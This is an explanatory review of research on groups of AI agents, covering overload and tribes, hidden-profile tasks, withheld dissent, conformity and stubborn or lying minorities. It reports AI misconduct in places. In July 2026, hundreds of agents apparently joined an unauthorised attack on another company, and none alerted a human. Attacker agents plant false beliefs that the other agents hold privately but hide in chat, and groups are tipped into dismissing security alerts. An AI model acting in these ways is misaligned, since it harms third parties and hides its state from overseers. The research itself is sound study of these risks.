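At capacity 2, adding tribes to the mixed learners reduced the share of rounds with an overload by 11.9 percentage points. Above capacity 4, tribes generally made overload slightly more common, although it was close to zero either way. With 15 agents, tribes reduced overload by 11.9 points when there were 0.4 units of capacity per agent and increased it by 8.9 points when there were 0.67. In groups of 7, 11 and 15, tribes went from reducing overload to increasing it at about half a unit per agent.

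The coin-flippers did better even where tribes helped, and the mixed learners usually did better without tribes where the resource was plentiful. Johnson concludes that letting agents form tribes is not worthwhile if the aim is to prevent overload. But the coin-flippers had the advantage of a request probability set to the capacity divided by the number of agents, and an operator would need to know both numbers to copy them.

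### Did the tribes really cancel out?

A simple example shows why half a unit per agent might be a turning point. Suppose seven agents receive the same forecast. Three follow it (p = 1), three oppose it (p = 0) and one has p = 0.5. On average, the followers make 3f requests, the opposers make 3(1 − f) and the last agent makes 0.5. The average total is 3.5, or half the group, whatever the forecast.

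But the results are the opposite of what we would expect if the tribes had simply cancelled each other out. Opposed crowds are least likely to cause overload when the capacity is above half the population, yet that is where Johnson's tribes made overload more common. For example, two perfectly opposed tribes of three and one extra agent would never make more than four requests, so they could not overload a capacity of five.

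Johnson attributes the benefit under scarcity to the size of the tribes. If each tribe acts as one but independently of the others, the variance of demand is proportional to the sum of the squared tribe sizes. For tribes of three, three and one, this sum is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19, compared with 49 for a single tribe of seven. For seven independent agents, the sum is only 7, which is consistent with the success of the coin-flippers.

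This explanation is probably incomplete. Smaller swings in demand prevent overload if average demand is below capacity, but if it is above capacity, a round avoids overload only when demand swings low enough. At capacity 1, the population with tribes overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, so steadier demand alone is unlikely to have helped. The tribes may also have reduced average demand. The experiment shows that tribes changed the rate of overload, but it is weak evidence that rivalry was the reason.

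### Who gained and who lost

Johnson reports that some agents "profit handsomely" while the system fails. At capacity 1, followers in tribes won 84.2% of the time. But an agent also wins by waiting during an overload, and only 8.5% of rounds had no overload. At least 75.7 of those 84.2 percentage points must therefore have come from waiting, which for a device such as a heart monitor would mean sending no data.

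The opposers did worse because they kept making requests when their models predicted no room. Wins were more evenly shared at intermediate capacities. For example, with a capacity of 4 and tribes of three and four, each tribe could win about half the time by taking turns.

Mori and Johnson's companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), measured more directly which agents got the resource, using larger commercial models in groups of three or four. Its "tribes" are types of individual behaviour that a clustering algorithm found, and the agents did not communicate or take sides. Nearly half the agents made requests in about 85% of rounds and rarely succeeded, because they kept overloading the resource together. Among the most cautious quarter, an agent's longest run without the resource averaged 73.5 rounds. Agents that made requests in about 59% of rounds did best.

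With four agents and a capacity of 2, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% if each agent had decided by coin toss. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that other settings also varied between these runs, so model size may not explain the difference. In another test with a capacity of 1, three agents that had all been told to be contrarian overloaded the resource in 70% of rounds, so that instruction doesn't help much when every agent receives it.

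### Are different models natural rivals?

Mixing models may not be enough to create opposed crowds. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) found almost no natural opposition between two models. Eleven agents played the minority game, some on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others on the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On a scale where 1 means two agents always match and −1 means they always differ, pairs of Pro agents in mixed groups scored between 0.22 and 0.25. Pairs of one Pro agent and one Flash-Lite agent scored between −0.05 and −0.01, so their choices were almost unrelated.

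Mixing still helped, because it made the crowd smaller. When all eleven agents ran on Pro, the variance of their choices was 2.59 times what coin tosses would produce. It fell to 1.6 times the coin-toss level with six Pro agents, and to about that level with three or fewer. A single Pro agent did slightly better than its weaker rivals, but six did clearly worse than theirs. These results come from one to three runs per setting, so they are only suggestive.

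Giving agents different information can lead them to make opposite choices. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of agents on GPT-5.4 mini repeatedly choose between two identical roads. If they split evenly, everyone's journey took 60 minutes. When the agents saw the previous day's travel times, about 70% chose the road that had been quieter, and journeys averaged 71 minutes. When they were instead told which road was quieter and warned that others might switch to it, only about 4% chose it. The rest crowded onto the other road, and journeys averaged 95 minutes.

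These two mistakes partly cancel out. If 30% of agents receive the warning and everyone keeps their usual habits, the share choosing the quieter road is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 4%, or about 50%. In groups of 20, warning five agents reduced the average journey to 65 minutes. The roads were less balanced than calculated, partly because agents behaved differently in a mixed group. The warned agents did not share an identity or help each other, so opposed habits shortened journeys without a faction.

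Opposition can also help the group as a whole while mostly benefiting one side. When 15 warned agents shared the roads with five people, the people learned to take the road that the agents avoided. The average journey was 71 minutes, compared with about 96 for a group of agents only, but the people averaged 44 minutes and the agents 80. Groups of 20 people without any agents averaged about 62 minutes. Without anyone organising them, some people usually took the quieter road and others usually avoided it.

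### Spreading requests without rivalry

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a later experiment in which nine agents each had one last chance to send a job to one of two servers. One server had room for six jobs and the other for two. All the agents saw that the larger server had just recovered from a failure. On four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose the larger server, so the group completed six jobs when it could have completed eight. A random number may be enough to make identical agents choose differently.

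The researchers then showed each agent a number without explaining what it was for. Nine agents on GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average when they all saw the same number and 7.25 when each saw a different one. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also improved to 7.25, but agents on Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna still nearly always chose the larger server. When the researchers told agents with low numbers to use the smaller server and the rest to use the larger one, the Haiku agents did spread their requests, and their average rose to 7.46.

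Identical agents lost nothing by all choosing the larger server when there was enough capacity or time. This was true on both Haiku and Luna for groups with only six jobs left and for groups with one more round to finish. If the nine coding agents share a few test machines and can wait their turn, a simple queue will work better than splitting them into rival groups.

### From seven agents to thousands

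Johnson argues that operators can use the ratio of capacity to agents to choose a design before deploying agents. In one example, a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations should use identical, simple software, while a city with five stations should use different models that learn. A game with two choices, a fixed capacity and at most 15 agents is limited evidence for this advice. Real drivers can queue, book a time or pay more, and the number of cars that need charging changes during the day.

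When agents act independently, total demand varies less relative to the population as the population grows. If each agent decides whether to use a resource by tossing a coin, the standard deviation of demand is 5% of the population for 100 agents and 0.5% for 10,000. But if every pair of agents has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is about 16% in both cases, because a larger population doesn't average out a tendency that its members share.

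Choosing models from rival companies may not prevent this. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, compared how seven models traded in 64 market scenarios, after removing the part of their behaviour that corrected a wrong price. More capable models behaved more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Combining many models could cut the variance of the remaining behaviour by only about half, compared with a single model.

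Similar behaviour helped when the agents had accurate information, because adding more of them brought prices closer to their true value. When they all read the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Mixed markets had problems too. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), markets with the same mix of six models produced price bubbles about half the time, although most of those models did not tend to create bubbles on their own.

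Two perfectly opposed factions would cancel out in a population of any size, but only if they stayed balanced. By Hart and Johnson's formula, two factions totalling 10,000 agents are steadier than 10,000 agents tossing coins only if the factions' sizes differ by fewer than 100. But even a split of 6,500 to 3,500 would be steadier than 10,000 agents whose choices have a correlation of 0.1. So rivalry could help a large population whose members can't choose independently, as long as each faction reliably does the opposite of the other.

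## When can a dissenting minority correct a group's mistake?

A minority can correct a group's mistake if its members state what they know and enough of the others reconsider. Groups of AI agents often fail at one or both, even on problems that a single agent with all the facts would solve easily. In experiments on people, having a single ally made dissenters much less likely to give in. This is a good reason to think a faction could help, but allies have not reliably had the same effect among AI agents.

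### When the shared facts are misleading

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, in which the facts everyone shares favour a wrong option and only facts held by single members reveal the right one. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, so it looks like the worst choice.

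Each agent also knows one thing that the others don't. Agent 1 knows that the river is just below the bridge, and agent 2 knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Agent 3 knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and agent 4 knows that a massive fire is blocking the truck. The first two facts together rule out the bridge and the other two rule out the tunnel, which leaves the driveway up North Hill. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs, so agent 1 has no particular reason to mention the river. It may hold part of the answer without disagreeing with anyone.

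People find these tasks hard too. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 review of the experiments, which found that human groups talk much more about the facts they share than about those only one member has. When Li and colleagues tested people on three tasks, accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, but people who had all the facts from the start reached 60.4%. The accuracy of GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, while agents with all the facts reached 73.3%.

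On a larger set of 65 tasks, groups of agents on 15 models averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the facts averaged 80.7%. Larger groups did worse. Li and colleagues found that agents could use a fact once one of them had mentioned it, but rarely tried to find out what the others knew. The low scores are partly due to how the researchers chose the tasks. They generated most automatically and kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents nearly always got wrong with partial information and nearly always got right with all of it. The scores therefore measure how well groups recover from a misleading start, not how often they go wrong in ordinary work.

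Anthropic ran a similar test in which groups of four agents discussed two options, in scenarios such as hiring or buying property, and then voted. Over 400 runs per model, the better option won a majority about 85% of the time in groups running on Mythos 5, but only 17% to 36% of the time on the other models. Single agents with all the facts chose it nearly 100% of the time. Choosing at random would have been right half the time, so groups on most of the models did worse with the shared facts and the discussion than they would have by chance.

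A lone objector may be lying, so making agents more willing to believe one would not be a complete solution. Anthropic also tested agents that relied on reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Mythos 5 did well both at using information that only one agent had and at coping with a single liar, which suggests that a capable agent can check a claim against other reports instead of trusting everyone a little more or less.

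### A theory of withheld dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, developed a mathematical theory of when discussion can rescue a group that starts out mostly wrong. Each agent has a private answer and a public answer, and each answer is either right or wrong. In every round, an agent sees the public answers that some of the others gave in the previous round. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer. If most of them don't, three quantities matter:

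- The withholding rate, c, is the probability that the agent states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- The internalisation rate, a, is the probability that an agent that has done this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
- The net correction rate, γ, is how much more readily agents that see disagreement switch from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

The last of these, the net correction rate γ, combines two others, ρ and r. An agent that has stated an answer reconsiders it with probability ρ multiplied by the share of visible answers that differ from its own, so the probability is ρ if they all differ. An agent that reconsiders ends up with the right answer with probability r. This gives γ = ρ(2r − 1), which is zero if reconsidering is no better than tossing a coin (r = 0.5).

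Now suppose that nearly all the agents in a large group favour a design that loses customers' orders, and a few privately know better. Each of these few sees a majority against it. On average, three things happen in a round for every agent that is right:

- The minority loses ca members, because some agents withhold their answer and then adopt the majority's.
- It loses another (1 − c)ρ(1 − r), because some agents state their answer but then reconsider and get it wrong.
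- It gains (1 − c)ρr, because agents in the majority see a right answer and switch to it.

To find the third quantity, we assume that each agent sees q others. An agent that sees one right answer among them switches to it with probability ρr/q. About q agents see each answer, so each right answer an agent states leads ρr others to switch, on average.

Subtracting the second quantity from the third gives (1 − c)ρ(2r − 1), which is (1 − c)γ. The minority therefore grows if

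(1 − c)γ > ca

Moving the terms that contain c to one side gives γ > c(γ + a), so the withholding rate has to be below a critical value:

c* = γ/(γ + a)

For example, if a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55, so a correct minority can take over the group if its members withhold their answer less than about 55% of the time.

The researchers also write the balance as a single factor:

Λ(c) = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

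With the same values of a and γ, Λ is 1 − 0.15 + 0.42 = 1.27 when c is 0.3, so a correct minority grows. When c is 0.7, Λ is 1 − 0.35 + 0.18 = 0.83, so the minority dies out. Whether Λ is above or below 1 determines which of these happens, but Λ is not the exact growth per round, because agents respond to the previous round's answers. With ρ = 1 and r = 0.8, which give γ = 0.6, the minority in the first case would grow by about 18% a round, not 27%.

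According to the theory, withholding alone cannot trap a group in a mistake. If agents never internalise what they say (a = 0), c* is 1, so even a very reticent minority will eventually grow. But if γ is zero or negative, complete openness won't help, because the agents that reconsider are at least as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. A group above c* can still reach the right answer if enough of its members start with that answer.

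The threshold exists only if each agent sees at least three others. An agent that sees just one other treats that agent's answer as the majority's, so a single correct agent can always persuade its partner. The theory also assumes only two possible answers, which is the hardest case for a correct minority because, with more options, the agents that are wrong may disagree with one another.

### Testing the theory

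To test the theory, Mansuri and colleagues gave language models a hidden-profile task in which five copies of one model chose between two job candidates. Every finding about a candidate was positive and counted equally, so the better candidate was the one with more findings. A shared briefing contained three findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. Most agents also had three private findings, two for the stronger candidate and one for the weaker. Such an agent sees four findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. But if all five agents have private findings like these and pool them, the group sees 11 findings for the stronger candidate and 8 for the weaker.

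In some tasks, up to three agents had enough extra findings to identify the stronger candidate from the start. The researchers ran 120 tasks on each of nine models. The agents gave a first answer and then had three rounds of discussion, in which each could publish a recommendation and reveal one of its private findings. The researchers also asked each agent for its own answer in a separate message, and told it that nobody on the panel would see the reply.

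The researchers compared three instructions. One told agents to state their honest answer even if everyone else disagreed, one didn't mention disagreement, and one told them that the team valued agreement and that contradicting it in public had negative consequences. Agents withheld their answers least under the first instruction and most under the third. The researchers then measured how much discussion improved on an earlier vote. The improvement was smaller the further a group's withholding rate was above its own critical value.

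That pattern could have some other cause, so Mansuri and colleagues also controlled the withholding rate directly on four of the models. When they replaced every public answer with the majority's, the gain from discussion nearly disappeared. When they used each agent's private answer instead, only groups on GPT-4o-mini gained more. Agents on the other three models already gave the same answer in public and in private. The researchers had recorded their predictions beforehand, and the results moved in the predicted directions.

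This is good evidence that a group needs to hear dissent to benefit from discussion. It also shows that telling agents to be more open has limited value, because if agent 9 has already come to believe the design is fine, it has no objection to share.

The researchers repeated the experiment on three outside benchmarks. The pattern was the same on HiddenBench, Li and colleagues' set of 65 tasks, and on MedEInst, a set of medical cases in which one finding changes the correct diagnosis. It was unclear on MuSiQue, where agents combine facts from several documents to answer a question. The net correction rate on MuSiQue was negative in every setting, so the theory predicted no recovery from a wrong majority, yet discussion still improved the answers. Mansuri and colleagues suggest that this happened because the wrong answers were spread over many phrases and because documents stayed visible once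 an agent had revealed them.

Agents were also more willing to disagree when they had stronger evidence. They withheld their answers least on tasks where a single private clue could rule out an option, and most on the medical cases, where most private clues were neutral. If coding agents behave the same way, one that has seen an order get lost in a test it ran is more likely to speak up than one with a vague worry about the design.

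### Why switching reasoning off helped

Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Mansuri and colleagues turned this reasoning off in five models and down to the lowest available setting in a sixth. Groups built on each of the six models gained more from discussion as a result.

The internalisation rate fell or stayed the same and the net correction rate rose. This raised the critical value c*, so the groups could recover even if more of their members withheld dissent. The agents did not become consistently more open. With reasoning on, agents more often came to share the majority's view in private and were less likely to switch to a correct minority's answer.

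One plausible explanation is that careful thought leads to the wrong answer when most of the visible evidence supports that answer. The logs are consistent with this. When agents on reasoning models switched from an earlier answer to the majority's, the shared evidence they could see usually favoured the majority.

Reasoning models also tended to reveal findings that supported their current choice. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers, more often shared enough evidence to settle the question, but it was worse at using that evidence. Groups almost never answered correctly without enough shared evidence, so a group's accuracy was roughly how often it had enough evidence multiplied by how often it then answered correctly. Suppose one group has enough evidence 80% of the time and then answers correctly half the time, while another has enough only 30% of the time but then answers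 correctly 90% of the time. The first group will be right in 40% of cases and the second in 27%, even though the second is better at using evidence.

Reasoning can also help agents resist a wrong majority, so it would be a mistake to conclude that agents generally work better together without it. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, asking models to reason halved the rate at which they adopted a majority's wrong answer, from 13.3% to 6.7%. But those models had already answered each question correctly alone, so reasoning could lead them back to the right answer. In a hidden-profile task, most agents can't work out the answer from what they know. Whether reasoning helps or misleads an agent may therefore depend on whether the agent has the facts it needs.

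### What the theory leaves out

Mansuri and colleagues count an agent as withholding dissent if it privately disagreed with the majority in one round and publicly agreed with it in the next, even if new evidence had changed its mind. Only agents whose private answer still differs from the majority's are withholding dissent in the usual sense. If a is 0.5, they make up half of those counted.

It is also uncertain how much dissent itself causes agents to reconsider. The theory assumes that agents reconsider more often when they see more disagreement. The researchers checked this by shuffling the dissent in the logs and found the expected relationship in only a minority of settings. They therefore treat γ as a record of how often answers improved or got worse, not as the effect of dissent.

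The theory also leaves out evidence, since its agents respond only to answers. It underestimated how often real groups recovered from a wrong majority, and those recoveries happened when private clues became public. Agents 1, 2 and 3 may therefore do more good by publishing the failed test than by voting against the design in every round.

In a different experiment, answers given without reasons were less effective at correcting models than at misleading them. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had models answer a question, showed them the answers of six scripted peers, and asked again. When the peers disagreed among themselves, models abandoned 15.6% of their right answers, and this rose to 62.9% when all six gave the same wrong answer. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose from 32.7% to 51.5%.

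Part of this difference may arise because the questions that models first got wrong were harder. The four models were also small and behaved very differently. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B corrected only 5% of its wrong answers. Still, six unanimous peers who gave no reasons corrected only about half of the mistakes, so a minority that gives no reasons will probably do worse.

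Mansuri and colleagues' experiments had further limits. The main task had only two options, all the agents in a group ran on the same model, and the discussions lasted only three rounds within a single session. The agents' private answers also may not reflect beliefs. Most important for understanding factions, the dissenters had no shared identity, no private channel and no history of supporting one another.

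### Asch's single ally

The best-known reason to expect organised dissent to last longer comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments on people in the 1950s. In the procedure *LLMs Trust Their Own* describes, a participant had to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth, after seven to nine actors had answered aloud. The right answer was obvious, but in some rounds all the actors gave the same wrong one. Participants went along with them about 32% of the time. When one of the actors gave the right answer, this fell to about 5.5%.

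If agents reacted in the same way, a faction would have an important advantage over a lone objector, because its members always have an ally.

Mansuri and colleagues' theory doesn't include this effect. If all nine coding agents can see one another's answers, agent 1 withholds its own with probability c whether it has two allies or none, because the majority is against it either way. But under the theory, if having an ally reduced c from 0.7 to 0.3 in the earlier example, a correct minority would grow instead of dying out.

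*LLMs Trust Their Own* tested whether one ally helps a model resist a wrong majority. It used 12 open-weight models and questions that each model had answered correctly alone. The model saw the answers of seven scripted peers, who were either all wrong or all wrong except for one ally. An ally without a group label did not produce the sharp drop in conformity seen in people. The researchers then labelled the peers as members of the model's own group or of another group. The table shows how often models adopted the majority's wrong answer.

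| Who gave the wrong answer | No ally | Ally from the model's own group | Ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

An ally from the same group as the majority made almost no difference. An ally from the model's own group helped it resist outsiders. But when the model's own group was wrong, a correct outsider made the model more likely to follow the group's mistake.

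These results suggest that a visible label helps a faction's members resist the majority but makes it harder for them to persuade it. Suppose that agents 1, 2 and 3 share one label and the other six share another. When agent 2 is under pressure to give in, agent 1 is an ally from its own group against a majority of outsiders, and models conformed least in that situation. But when agent 1 tries to convince agent 4, it is an outsider contradicting agent 4's own group, and models conformed most in that situation.

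When models explained their reasoning before answering, a correct outsider no longer pushed them towards their own group's mistake, while an ally from their own group still reduced conformity to outsiders, from 5.6% to 3.9%. All these effects are small, and they were measured in single replies to peers who answered with only a letter. A faction that argued its case over several weeks could have a much larger effect or no effect.

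Other experiments also disagree about whether allies reduce conformity, and the answer seems to depend on the model and the task. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 69.9% of the time when all six other agents agreed and 32.6% of the time when only three did. But Qwen2 72B's conformity rose from 30.0% to 39.9% when one of the six dissented. *LLMs Trust Their Own* cites one study in which a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks and another in which a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions.

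A bloc that already has a few members may gain little by recruiting more. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but that ten peers often moved them no further than five. The models conformed readily when the peers' answer was close to their own, and hardly at all when it was far away. Agents 1, 2 and 3 might therefore make more progress by asking for a one-hour delay to repeat their test than by asking the group to abandon the design.

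### Would organised dissent last longer?

An agent that quietly refuses to join in a group's mistake gives the others no reason to reconsider it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an unauthorised attack on another company, some of them reasoning that their peers were already taking part. One agent declined to join, but *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found none that tried to alert a human.

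The experiments on allies can't show that a second objector would have changed this. They measure whether one model gives in when it sees a scripted ally, not whether agents that share an identity keep raising an objection through many decisions or whether the rest of the group eventually accepts it.

The closest evidence comes from Del Giudice and colleagues' games with science questions, in which labelled groups did worse. But the blocs in those groups had formed around the names of model families. A bloc that forms because its members have all seen the same failed test might behave differently, since they could show that test to the others.

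To test this directly, researchers could give three of nine agents the same decisive fact. In one version, the three would object separately, without knowing who else had the fact. In another, they would share a private channel and a memory file over a series of decisions. The researchers could then compare how long the objection lasted and how often the group reached the right answer. They would also need to repeat the test with a false "fact", to see whether the same arrangement helps a mistaken minority spread its error.

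## Can an organised minority take over a group of agents?

A small group of agents that never change their position can sometimes convert a much larger group, which may keep its new position after the small group leaves. This is the main danger in protecting dissent, because a minority that refuses to give in may be mistaken or hostile. A takeover is easier when the other agents only weakly prefer their original position. A single liar may be enough if the others cannot check the facts.

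### Fifty agents and a stubborn minority

Three of the researchers who studied majority-following among agents later tested whether a committed minority, a subgroup that never changes its position, could exploit this tendency (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026, *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*). Populations of 50 agents chose between two opinions. As in the earlier experiment, the agents had no memory and chose one at a time after seeing everyone else's current opinion. The researchers used nine models (Llama 3.1 8B, two versions of Gemma 3, four of Qwen, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5 mini) and 100 pairs of opinions, on topics from gun control to pizza and pasta.

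On some topics, the outcome depended on how many agents started with each opinion. When 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification. When 45 of them began with biological sex classification, the group nearly always kept that opinion. The researchers call this second result "collective misalignment", meaning that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would choose from an even start, whether or not that opinion is false or harmful.

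The researchers then added stubborn agents to the population and later removed them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents (41% of the enlarged group) switched the other 50 to the second opinion, and the 50 kept it after the 35 had gone. On renewable energy, even a majority of 225 stubborn agents (82% of the enlarged group) had only a temporary effect.

### Why the group does not switch back

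When a system's state depends on its history as well as its present conditions, physicists call this hysteresis. For example, a steel needle stays magnetised after someone takes the magnet away. De Marzo and colleagues extended the equation for majority-following to include a preference. An agent picks the first opinion with probability

P = ½(1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

Here m is the average of the opinions the agent sees, which ranges from −1 to 1; β is the majority force (the ratio J/T in the earlier equation); and h is the agents' own preference for the first opinion.

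Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1, so an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 60% of the time. The table shows what the equation predicts if 50 such agents hold the first opinion and someone adds stubborn opponents, then removes them.

| Stubborn opponents | Ordinary agents holding the first opinion, as opponents arrive | As opponents leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 3% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |
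| 10 | 93% | 3% |
| 15 | 3% | 3% |

Ten opponents make little difference, because every ordinary agent still sees a clear majority for the first opinion. Fifteen opponents shrink this majority enough that some ordinary agents switch, which shrinks it further, until nearly everyone has switched. The tipping point is between 14 and 15 opponents. When the 15 leave, the remaining agents keep the new opinion because they see that the others hold it, and their slight preference for the old one is too weak to bring them back.

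An operator could reverse the switch by adding stubborn agents on the original side. By the same equation, six would be enough, because the agents already prefer that side.

With a stronger preference, the group recovers without help. If h = 0.3, an agent that sees an even split picks the first opinion 77% of the time. It then takes about 27 opponents to switch the group, and the group switches back when they leave. In general, a group can get stuck on the opinion it does not prefer only if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

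√(1 − 1/β) − artanh(√(1 − 1/β))/β

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2, this limit is about 0.27.

### How small can the minority be?

More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below this limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and 30% for GPT-5 mini. To test the limit, the researchers started each group on the side it did not prefer, using 20 random pairs per model. The limit correctly separated the groups that stayed on that side from those that switched to the one they preferred.

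These percentages show how often a group can get stuck, not how easily a minority can make it switch. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough "in some cases", but they don't say in how many. Their equation suggests that if agents have no preference, the number of stubborn agents has to exceed about 10% of the number of ordinary agents when β = 1.5, 19% when β = 2 and 32% when β = 3. If the agents prefer their current position, it takes more stubborn agents. A minority below 10% should therefore succeed mainly when agents follow the majority weakly or already hold an opinion they don't prefer, although a small group may also switch by chance.

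The larger models tended to follow the majority more closely. According to the equation, this makes a group harder to tip but more likely to stay tipped. Group size may also matter. In tests of three models with 20 to 500 agents, the majority force stayed the same or rose slightly as the group grew, and the agents' own preference weakened. Most of the older models, by contrast, followed the majority less closely in large groups.

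If agents 1, 2 and 3 never change their position, there is one stubborn agent for every two others, well above the tipping point in the table. But the equation describes large groups better than a group of nine, and real coding agents can base their decisions on more than the agents in the experiment could. Those agents could not exchange arguments, and if a model could reason, the researchers turned its reasoning off or down to a minimum. Every agent also received a new random name at each step, so no agent could notice that the same ones never changed their minds.

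### A population that recovered

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. The researchers had 12 agents running Llama 3.1 8B decide whether to escalate a security alert to a human or dismiss it. The agents met in random pairs and remembered their last five encounters, and the prompt rewarded them for matching their partner. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

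The other agents dismissed the alert about 61% of the time with two attackers, 66% with four and 68% with five. The researchers had used the agents' behaviour before the attack to predict all three figures to within one percentage point. An operator might use the same method to estimate a group's vulnerability without attacking it.

When the researchers replaced the six attackers with honest agents after 5 or 30 rounds, dismissals returned close to their old level. Recovery was less steady in four other runs, in which the researchers removed the attackers without replacing them. Each of these four groups later had at least one stretch of several rounds in which three-quarters of the remaining agents again chose to dismiss.

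The two studies may be compatible. De Marzo and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B follows the majority relatively weakly, and groups running on it did not get stuck on the gender question. Magistrali and Shani's measurements suggest that their agents also responded too weakly to one another to sustain a second stable position, although the uncertainty is too large to rule one out. Their result therefore doesn't show that groups running on other models would recover.

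Magistrali and Shani also cite *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), in which Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli found that committed minorities could overturn conventions that populations of language models had formed. A convention should be easier to overturn than a preference, because the main reason to follow it is that others do. For the same reason, a new convention should last once everyone has adopted it. It may not matter who started the change if the coding agents switch to a new style of naming files, but it matters much more if they start ignoring lost orders instead of reporting them.

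### When one liar is enough

A minority may need even fewer members when it can argue. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents spend 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. Some were attackers that kept insisting on the same false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked the other agents for their answers.

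Without an attacker, only 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer. With one attacker, 44.8% of the other agents did, and with three, 60.5% did. Having more honest agents barely helped. On some of the same questions, 45.6% of honest agents ended with the false answer when each was paired with one attacker, compared with 39.3% in the groups of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant.

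Most of this influence did not appear in the conversation. With three attackers, the honest agents gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it publicly in only 19.7%. This is roughly the opposite of withheld dissent, in which agents agree in public but disagree in private. Huang and colleagues compare it to research on people, in which majorities mostly change what others say and minorities mostly change what others think. An operator who reads only the chat could miss much of a takeover.

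Agents that still gave the right answer in private rejected the false claim in only 61.9% of their turns. In the rest, they hedged, ignored it or, rarely, endorsed it. Knowing the answer beforehand also gave little protection. Two models each knew 85% of the facts, but one abandoned 25% of them and the other 80%.

These attackers succeeded with a much smaller share of the group than most of De Marzo and colleagues' thresholds, possibly because no majority had formed before they spoke. The agents also had no way to look anything up, and many of the facts, such as a painter's birthplace, were obscure. Coding agents that can run a test for lost orders should be harder to fool about them.

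In other experiments, agents' messages to one another made the minority look more successful than it was. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (2026) found that neutral agents drifted towards a persistently biased minority but copied its rhetoric more than its position. Haider and Vosoughi's *Misalignment Contagion* (2026) examines whether a misaligned minority can shift aligned agents as they deliberate, and Mansuri and colleagues cite it among studies in which agents responded differently when assured of privacy. To measure a minority's influence, researchers therefore need to question agents privately as well as read their messages.

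A hostile agent may also affect how others describe their own values. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026), three agents played five rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma. When one player was told to win by any means and another to value cooperation, the third player's agreement with Machiavellian statements rose by 36 percentage points on Llama 3.3 70B and 25 points on DeepSeek-V3.2. It hardly changed on gpt-oss-120b and fell by 8 points on Qwen2.5 72B. When all three players had ordinary instructions, the changes on Llama and DeepSeek were 6 and 14 points.

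Repeating the third player's instructions worsened the change on Llama to 45 points. Adding statements that the model had tended to agree with before the game, such as one about treating people with kindness, reduced it to 4 points. These scores come from questionnaires, so they don't show that the agent would behave worse at work.

### The cost of trusting or ignoring a lone voice

The obvious defence against a takeover is to make agents more sceptical of minorities, but they may then ignore a minority's correct warning. Anthropic tested both sides of this problem.

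In the lying-scout experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not see, such as which of two routes to take. It received reports from four scripted sources ("scouts"), one of which sometimes lied. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report.

Anthropic compared the agent with two simple strategies. One trusted every scout and averaged all the reports. The other ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

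In Anthropic's hidden-profile task, by contrast, agents had to believe another agent that knew something they didn't. Anthropic points out that simply making agents more or less trusting would help with one problem and worsen the other.

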